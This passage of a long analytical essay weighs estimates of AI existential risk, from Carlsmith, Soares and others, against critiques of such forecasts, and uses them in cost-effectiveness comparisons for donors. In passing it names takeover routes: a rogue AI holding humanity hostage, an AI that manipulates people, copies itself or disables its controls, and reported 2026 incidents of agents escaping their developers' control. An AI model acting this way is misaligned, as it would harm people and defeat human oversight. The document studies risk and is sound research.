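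Soares (2022) developed the idea in a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. A disjunctive argument holds if any one of several things happens, while a conjunctive argument needs all of them. Soares thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous, and that avoiding ruin requires a good technical solution, competent behaviour inside the teams building AI, and a world able to use the solution well. He had found that people mistakenly took him to be predicting a narrow and unlikely sequence of disasters.

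The post accepts that the correction Soares urged on Carlsmith about catastrophe also applies to survival. The requirements for survival are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Listing more requirements therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about human competence. He also grants that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. His confidence therefore rests mainly on a low opinion of how institutions behave, and he cites the American government's response to Covid-19 as evidence.

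Carlsmith found the reversed example helpful but didn't think the three conditions were really necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If there is even a 20% chance of surviving when some condition fails, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%. A reader of the later post similarly argued that the argument depends on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If people could survive several failed attempts, much less would need to go right.

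Lifland objects that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how people might avoid a catastrophe. He thinks they should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and stays that way. He compares this to a board game, where a good player looks for positions from which victory is fairly secure. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down and are using safe systems to stop anyone else from building dangerous ones.

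The two questions can feel very different when there are many developers. Suppose that 20 organisations each have a 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over. Any one of them will probably not release such a system, but if their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Carlsmith's fourth premise formally covers this, since it concerns whether "some" deployed systems do great damage, and Lifland agrees that the wording should technically be fine. But he thinks readers still picture one company and one system, and choose their probability accordingly. Carlsmith answered that a full account of success would include misuse, other existential risks and merely mediocre futures, none of which he set out to estimate. He accepted that the report could have stressed more the need to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems.

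### What the 2.6% estimate leaves out

Harms finds all three parts of the fallacy in the five stages behind Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%. He objects particularly to a remark that many of the steps are uncertain on the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. To show where this can lead, he splits the next century into years. Since nobody knows much about a year like 2093, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year may sound reasonable, but it implies a 63% chance of being killed within the century. That figure depends on how finely someone chose to divide the century. Because the example produces a high risk, it also shows that the fallacy doesn't always favour sceptics.

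He also thinks two of the stages, ordinary training and better alignment methods, count the same evidence twice. Some of the better methods on Bentham's Bulldog's list are themselves forms of training, such as using reinforcement learning to direct a system's drives or training it in many environments. If ordinary training has already failed, these deserve much less confidence. Detecting that an AI is scheming doesn't repair it. Detection might frighten people into shutting the AI down, but that belongs to the separate stage about near misses.

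Harms asks why the two stages are separate, since a 70% chance of success at each amounts to a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. Asking directly how likely alignment is to succeed in time is a useful test of the 2.6% estimate. Someone who answers 91% can keep that estimate, while someone who answers 80% should put the risk at 5.8%, with every other number unchanged.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that his case differs from Silver's because a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI might be unable to defeat humanity even if it had given no warning. This answers the charge that he forgot to use conditional probabilities, but not the charge of double counting, which has to be settled by going through the evidence for each stage.

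Then there are the routes the five stages omit. Harms names several:

- People could misuse an AI that does what its owners want. (Bentham's Bulldog estimates this separately, at 8%.)
- One rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill everyone, even if nearly all other AI systems were safe.
- People could lose influence gradually, as AI outcompetes them or they give up more and more of what makes them human to keep pace with it.
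- Something could go wrong that nobody has thought of.

Additional routes to catastrophe raise the total risk, but they don't all make the same grant more valuable. If a foundation learns that misuse adds eight percentage points to the total risk, it has a stronger reason to work on AI in general but no new reason to fund research that only prevents misalignment. Unknown routes are even harder to budget for, because nobody can say what work would block them.

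How much omitted routes matter also depends on the model. Carlsmith doubts that scenarios outside his premises make up even half of the risk from power-seeking AI, because almost any takeover story includes powerful systems, great damage and a loss of control. *Multiple stages of fallacy* agrees that people overrate this part of the objection.

### How many routes can inflate a number

Sceptics can reply that multiplying stages is not a fallacy at all. For any three events,

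P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is always true. But people can put the wrong numbers into it or treat a step as necessary when it isn't.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The estimate was of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a company freezes a person at death and someone later revives them. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had considered other routes and found them negligible. He was also not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine being properly surprised by several steps in a row, and that forecasts made this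 way therefore deserve less trust.

Kaufman added that two alleged failures, his and Silver's, are weak evidence of how well the method does in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares that get through each stage, and they do better than they would by guessing the total. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook page, quoted by a reader of Yudkowsky's post, had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time, though this is only one person's memory. The method is also easier to apply in business than to AI, since a company can measure last month's customers at every stage and nobody has measured an AI takeover. Still, the critics have offered little evidence that staged estimates usually come out too low.

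A list of routes can mislead just as badly in the other direction, by exaggerating the risk. Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%. Adding them gives 30%, which is right only if no two can happen together. The chance of at least one is 27.1% if they are independent, and 10% if they always happen together. With ten independent routes at 20% each, it reaches 89%, and someone who is alarmed can always think of another route to add. People seldom do this calculation in public. Instead they say that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning that any one route is enough, and leave readers to guess the total, which makes the exaggeration harder to detect than if they gave figures.

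The earlier example of hard and easy worlds can also be applied to three separate routes to catastrophe, each 50% likely and any one of which is enough. The risk would be 87.5% if the routes were independent, but it is 63.5% if half the worlds are hard and half are easy. A shared cause raises the combined probability when every step must happen and lowers it when any one is enough. Anyone who criticises Carlsmith's 5% because its steps are linked has to apply the same correction to a list of ways the world could end.

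Carlsmith thinks arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, meaning the extent to which they depend on several separate claims all being true, and that a good breakdown should reflect it. For example, the prediction that a person will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several independent events, so it would be perverse to estimate its probability in one go. He sees at least two or three separate claims in the argument about AI: that it arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

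### Writing the argument both ways

Writing the argument in more than one form exposes some of these errors. The appendix to Carlsmith's report restates it as an argument that things will be fine. There is a 35% chance that nobody can build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. If people can, there is a 65% chance that safe systems are not much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. If safe systems are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that the unsafe ones don't cause a catastrophe. These three ways of avoiding catastrophe contribute 35%, 42% and 18%, for a total of 95%, which matches the 5% risk.

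This exercise can reveal when someone gives low probabilities to any claim they consider because doubt feels responsible. Someone who gave 40% to both "alignment will be much harder" and "alignment will not be much harder" would notice that the two should add up to 100%. Changing the number of steps can reveal middling probabilities, as it did with Soares's 77% and 69%.

Neither exercise reveals a failure to update. Reversing a premise keeps its assumptions, so a person who underestimated the link between two steps will underestimate it again. A better check is to make the shared cause a separate premise, as Carlsmith suggests doing with Trump's talent as a campaigner, and estimate the result with and without it. Considering the hard and easy worlds separately does the same thing.

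Restating Carlsmith's argument in positive form also doesn't add any missing routes to catastrophe, because both versions start from the same list. Soares noticed that catastrophe in the positive version still requires every step to happen, while any one of three lucky breaks is enough for survival. He proposes writing a separate list of what survival requires and comparing the two results. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for survival leaves 72.5% of futures unaccounted for. In some of those futures, people survive without meeting all three conditions on the survival list. In the rest, catastrophe arrives by a route Carlsmith didn't list. How that person divides the 72.5% affects the final estimate far more than whether any single premise deserves 40% or 50%.

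## The view that these probabilities are too unreliable to set priorities

Carlsmith, Lifland and Soares answered the same six questions and got 5%, 30% and 69%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody has good grounds for picking any of these numbers. Their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that readers should demand evidence for forecasts of AI catastrophe, just as readers would if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years.

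A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to how often similar events have happened, deriving the probability from a theory people trust, or showing a record of skill at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do any of these for human extinction from AI.

### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, and someone has to choose it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate for car accidents by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is more debatable for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock points out that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international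 agreements or forced changes of currency.

People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons cannot tell us whether a company will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. An estimate based on the count would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it should not reassure anyone.

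This seems right about extinction as a whole, but less so about some of the steps towards it. Companies have released dangerous products before, and governments have responded to disasters, well or badly. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) also criticizes these probabilities, but partly on the ground that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. If so, past cases should help with a premise such as Carlsmith's fourth, on whether deployed systems do great damage. They help much less with the premises that have no precedent, which also need estimates before the probabilities can be multiplied together.

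### Theory

Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact causing a global catastrophe, even though no astronomer has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because asteroids are a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power the human brain uses and assume that AGI needs about as much. They find those assumptions far less reliable, and the calculation leaves out whether people would lose control of AGI.

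In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a better theoretical model would have to contain. They examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but took no view on whether it is true. The argument for it is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal can use almost anything as a resource, people need their environment to survive, and a powerful enough AI can get around any restriction.

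They explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurate its physics is otherwise. They apply the same reasoning to AI and derive conditions that a model must meet to test the argument for extinction risk from AI.

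| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Human values that are hard to define | A game with two moves, "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the AI can modify or take apart | A virtual conference site full of inert objects |
| An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst result is a crash |
| A way round restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself or disabling the controls | A model of Earth in the game Minecraft |
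| A serious attempt to describe reality | Chess, as a metaphor for a medieval war |

Finally, a rigorous theoretical argument needs a model simple enough for experts to find the AI's best strategies and prove that they are close to the best. Some versions of poker are simple enough, but they don't model extinction. The real world meets every condition in the table but is far too complicated for such proofs. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets all the conditions will also be too complicated. Experiments are an alternative, but they might require building the dangerous system. They conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

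The "might" is important because they have not shown that a simple enough model is impossible. They also grant that researchers could run useful experiments in a model too complicated for proofs, or study parts of the problem separately. A donor choosing between grants needs some evidence about which is better, a much lower standard than proof. The difficulty they describe counts most against people who claim on theoretical grounds to be nearly certain of either doom or safety.

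### Forecasters' records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past successes can't make up for the lack of frequencies or a theory, because AI extinction is too unlike anything forecasters have been right about. Calling elections accurately, for example, doesn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that extinction forecasts take decades to test.

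Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument about rare events. Suppose two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Both know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the other forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another standard way of marking forecasts. The error affects only one question in a hundred and changes the score only slightly each time, so luck has a much larger effect on the result. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically exaggerates rare risks, nobody can detect it from the record.

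That conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. If the two forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. There is also only a 5% chance that none of 300 unrelated events happens if each has a 1% probability, so an examiner with enough questions could identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks in general. The examiner still couldn't know whether skill with ordinary rare events carries over to AI, which makes the lack of similar cases a better objection than the number of questions needed.

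*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities help hold people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI milestones and economic effects are worth forecasting. But correctly predicting what AI could do in 2026 is a better reason to trust someone's forecast of when powerful systems will arrive than their forecast of whether those systems will kill everyone.

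Estimates of the risk vary widely between forecasters. In one tournament, the high-end estimates of AI experts were at least a hundred times the low-end estimates of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer leaning high. Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them aside. They think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting others.

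### What a government owes and a donor does not

Narayanan and Kapoor base that burden of proof on the view that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, if a government bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, the companies and users harmed by the ban can demand a justification, and a forecaster's hunch does not count as one. They also doubt that policymakers understand the probabilities. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

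They say that they object to using these forecasts in public policy, and that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation that pays for alignment research with its own money doesn't restrict anyone, so it doesn't carry the special burden of proof, but it still has to decide how to use a probability that may be only a guess.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extends the criticism from the probability of catastrophe to the effects of trying to prevent it. Limiting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it might also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to a single failure. The essay rejects cost-benefit analysis here because even the direction of an effect is uncertain. This objection does apply to donors. A reader of the 2024 essay raised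 a related difficulty. Asteroid risk has a clear baseline in what would happen if nobody did anything, but AI has no such baseline, since it exists only because people build it. Companies also make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecast of catastrophe therefore already depends on some assumed amount of safety work, and a donor can't use it to work out what more work would change.

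The 2025 essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements showed that it wasn't. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can yet know. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them less priority. The asteroid example supports the group's objection, since the astronomers responded to the 2% by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks. The disagreement matters when a decision can't wait for that research, because a 2% chance then justifies the same precaution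 whether it comes from ignorance or luck.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs stronger justification when it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, falls on people who would not directly cause those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government. They prefer spending on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. Later that year they republished the 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface in which they call current estimates no more rigorous than those of two years earlier. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan,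 2026) proposed a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents that summer.

This view is compatible with funding AI safety. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them.

### Unreliable does not mean low

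Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. They had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if it is high. They can answer that they oppose restrictions because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that this argument doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction. But it still depends on predictions about a technology with few precedents, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

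The estimates could also be wrong in either direction because nobody has a complete list of possible catastrophes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicine, where doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with AI, people can't even complete the list. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that could, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

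They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophe while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the results and commission the next story. The American government already does part of this for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. For AI, the team might describe a terrorist who uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

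The method should lengthen the list, but it will do less to make the probabilities reliable. The Atlanta exercise asked mainly about losses, which insurers can work out from property values, wages and medical costs. Underwriters estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe would have no record of claims to consult, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to them too. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy also showed that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to stay independent, and expect the underwriters to restrain excessive pessimism. That should limit the influence of storytellers who want to alarm people, although vivid detail could still sway the underwriters, who have to read the story.

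A total probability that covers only the catastrophes people have imagined may be too low. It could also be too high, because the forecasters whom Narayanan and Kapoor criticise may be too worried. Nobody has measured either error, so a reader who distrusts the 5% estimate has no good reason yet to replace it with 0.5%.

### What a range can settle

A foundation that refuses to name a probability still has to divide its money. Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and the best alternative saves a life for $5,000. If $1 billion of AI work removes 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability is 2.5%. A foundation that accepts those figures and gives nothing to AI work is acting as if the risk were below 2.5%. It may have another reason, such as a dislike of projects that will probably fail, so nobody can infer its beliefs from its budget alone. But it can't defend the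 budget just by saying that the probability is unknown.

It could use a range instead. Philosophers say a person has an imprecise credence when they treat every probability between, say, 0.1% and 20% as reasonable and don't choose among them. If the same option is better at every probability in the range, it can be chosen without settling on one number. Whether one option is better across the whole range here depends on how much of the risk the $1 billion removes.

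| Share of the risk removed by $1 billion | Cost per life saved if the risk is 0.1% | Cost per life saved if the risk is 20% | Better than $5,000 a life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,500 | $12.50 | Yes, throughout the range |
| 0.1% | $125,000 | $625 | Only if the risk is above 2.5% |
| 0.01% | $1.25 million | $6,250 | No, throughout the range |

People who disagree by a factor of 200 about the risk can still agree on the grant in the first and last cases, but not in the middle one. Some philosophers would let the foundation choose either option there. A more cautious rule compares the worst results in the range, which here favours the alternative at $5,000 a life over AI work at $125,000. That result depends on the rule, because a foundation that compared the best results would fund AI work.

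The 0.1% and the 20% are also judgements, so a sceptic can question them too. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.01% would leave the first case unsettled as well, because AI work would then cost up to $25,000 a life. The share of the risk removed is no easier to estimate, so a donor who uses a range for the probability needs one for that share as well.

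## The view that AI risk comes first even if its probability is low

Some people who put AI first would still do so if the risk were 1% rather than Carlsmith's 5%. They think reducing a small chance of losing everything can still be the best use of money, provided the money does reduce it. One version of their argument counts only people now alive. Another also counts everyone who might live later, and on some assumptions AI work then ranks ahead of malaria nets even if the risk is one in a million.

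### Counting only people now alive

Suppose there is a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. If $1 billion of AI safety work removes a hundredth of that risk, lowering it to 0.99%, the work saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. An alternative that saves a life for $5,000 costs four times as much. The two are equally good at the break-even probability:

break-even probability = money spent ÷ (share of the risk it removes × people at risk × cost of saving a life elsewhere)

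The break-even probability here is $1 billion ÷ (1% × 8 billion × $5,000), which is 0.25%, or one in 400. A donor can think the risk is higher than that without agreeing with Soares or Yudkowsky. Bentham's Bulldog, who argues against them, puts it about ten times higher.

If the same $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, saving each life costs $125,000, so tractability matters as much as probability. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match the alternative that saves a life for $5,000.

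| Probability of catastrophe | Who holds it | Share that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Carlsmith's low-end values | 2.5% |
| 1% | The example above | 0.25% |
| 2.6% | Bentham's Bulldog | 0.1% |
| 5% | Carlsmith in 2021 | 0.05% |
| 30% | Lifland | 0.008% |
| 69% | Soares | 0.004% |

To put AI risk first, someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% needs to believe that $1 billion removes at least one part in 2,000 of the risk. Nobody has measured what past spending achieved, so even a reduction this small can't be assumed.

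The calculation also counts every life equally, however many years the person would lose. Malaria nets mostly save young children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person has perhaps 40. The date of the catastrophe matters more. Someone aged 30 who would otherwise live to 75 loses 40 years if it comes in five years, but only five if it comes in forty. A later catastrophe would also kill many people not yet born, and this version of the argument doesn't count them. It is therefore much stronger if dangerous AI arrives soon.

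80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, attaches a similar condition to its list of the world's most pressing problems. If it cared only about people alive today, but still expected AGI to transform the world and to arrive as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) originally referred to AGI by 2030. Early in 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave each period a probability of less than half. A delay of five years makes little difference to the years of life at stake, while a delay of forty would remove most of them.

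### Counting future generations

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away. Their point of comparison is malaria nets, which they say save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, a tenth of the lowest figure in the 1–10% range they attribute to experts. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these figures, the spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000. If only the 8 billion people now alive counted, that would save 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

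Counting future people reverses the result. The smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider contains 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) lives. This assumes that people stay on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives a century. With that many future lives, $100 of AI work does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times as much as spending the same money on nets. The break-even probability falls to about one in four million. Their main estimate of the number of future lives, 10<sup>24</sup>, gives some weight to the possibility that people settle space and that there are conscious digital beings.

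They make the same calculation for two other threats to human survival.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

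On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only AI safety work is more cost-effective than distributing bed nets, but the estimate for AI has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures draw on decades of tracking and a known rate of collisions, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. AI ranks first because they judge an AI catastrophe to be far more likely and cheaper to prevent. They assume that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, but offer no calculation to support that figure.

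Greaves and MacAskill work out what it would take for their case to fail. If there are 10<sup>14</sup> future lives (their lowest estimate), the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They call this combination of figures unreasonable. But their case can fail without all three figures being so low. If the risk is 0.1% and the number of future lives stays the same, AI work saves fewer lives per dollar than bed nets once $1 billion removes less than about 0.00025% of the risk. A grant that accidentally raised the risk would also do harm on the same enormous scale as the benefit of lowering it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be overly pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

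Many people think that never being born is no loss to anyone, so they don't see the empty future after extinction as a reason to put AI first. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some AI catastrophes would leave the future populated but affect how well a vast number of lives go. A misaligned system might fill other planets with digital workers, or a dictator might use AI to make his rule permanent. This answers the objection for takeover and tyranny, but not for an AI that kills everyone. They also admit that their argument fails if a person gives even modestly less weight to welfare because it comes later. They reject that practice, as most moral philosophers do.

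The argument also depends on few people working on the problem. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether their thesis would hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise separate the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one that would still hold after substantial investment. AI safety still receives far less than a tenth of the world's output, but its funding has grown to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the best projects were funded first, the next billion dollars will remove less of the risk than an estimate made in 2021 suggests.

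### A funder that named its thresholds

Funders rarely say which probabilities would change their plans. One exception was the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more. Learning which was true would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

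| Claim | Fund's position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control of it leads to existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An analysis that moved the fund to one of these thresholds would win $500,000, and one that moved either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The starting positions were Beckstead's own betting odds. He thought Carlsmith's estimates for the separate premises were reasonable, though the final 5% was perhaps somewhat low.

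The lower threshold of 7% is far above the 0.25% at which AI work would be as cost-effective as saving a life for $5,000, even after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. A fund comparing AI with malaria nets would have had no obvious reason to reconsider at 7%. But the Future Fund's mission was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, so it was choosing between AI and causes such as pandemic prevention. A future of 10<sup>24</sup> lives raises the value of preventing either an AI catastrophe or a catastrophic pandemic, so halving the probability of one could change which comes first.

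None of the three claims was about how much of the risk a grant removes. Beckstead also worried that the fund might be right about the danger but working on the wrong aspects of it. Someone who proved this could have won one of the largest prizes only if the proof also changed one of the probabilities.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, which awarded $225,000 to six essays. When it announced the winners, it also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that had not been entered in the contest, and called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

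### Advisers and funders in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in many other fields until April 2025, when it decided to put nearly all its new work into AI. Its two main reasons were that AGI might come within a decade and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it. It called the decision "taking a bet" and acknowledged that the other fields would become more neglected. In May 2026, it still considered AI's existential-scale problems the most pressing "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026), and said its strategy would change if it stopped believing this.

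80,000 Hours also lists the assumptions its ranking depends on, including that AGI will be transformative and may arrive soon, that future generations matter, and that it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. Without these assumptions, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If it also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first.

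Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides its money more widely. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global health and was at first a bit sceptical about the attention to AI, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported that it was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving called that half a one-off surge, so it may not reflect how the organisation will divide its money in future. But Jeremy Klemin, a staff member, wrote in a newsletter that worldview diversification, the practice of funding causes that come out best under different moral and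 empirical assumptions, is among the concepts essential to its grantmaking.

Large gifts also change the comparison. In late 2025 GiveWell was funding programmes that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. In 2026 it had much more money to spend and lowered the bar to six times. If saving one more life had cost $5,000 before such a change, it would cost about $6,700 afterwards, and the break-even probability for AI work would fall from 0.25% to 0.19%. Growth in AI funding raises the break-even probability.

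William MacAskill has continued to promote the argument that relies on counting future generations. He and Greaves republished it in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which also includes work by critics.

### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some people now go further and claim that work on other causes has lost nearly all its value, because the effects of AI will overwhelm anything that work achieves.

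One argument for this view is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. But even if a superintelligence will soon design cheap meat that needs no animals, campaigning for better cages helps hens in the meantime. If a campaign would otherwise improve hens' lives for twenty years, a 50% chance that AI ends factory farming after ten reduces the campaign's expected benefit by only a quarter.

Inventing a solution is also not enough. Good drugs for HIV already exist, and people still die when governments cut the programmes that deliver them. Meat companies will have AI too, and a system aligned with what most people want today might make factory farms cheaper and larger. The argument could apply to AI safety too, since a donor who expects AI to solve everything might expect it to solve alignment.

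Defenders can answer some of these objections. AI might provide an efficient way to make meat, and investors could build many factories at once, so the change might take a couple of years rather than decades. Alignment is a special case, because people can't rely on an AI to fix the problem that makes it untrustworthy. The defenders' argument works best for problems that are mostly technical and that nobody profits from, such as malaria, and for projects that would take many years to produce results. It works badly where progress depends on changing laws or attitudes.

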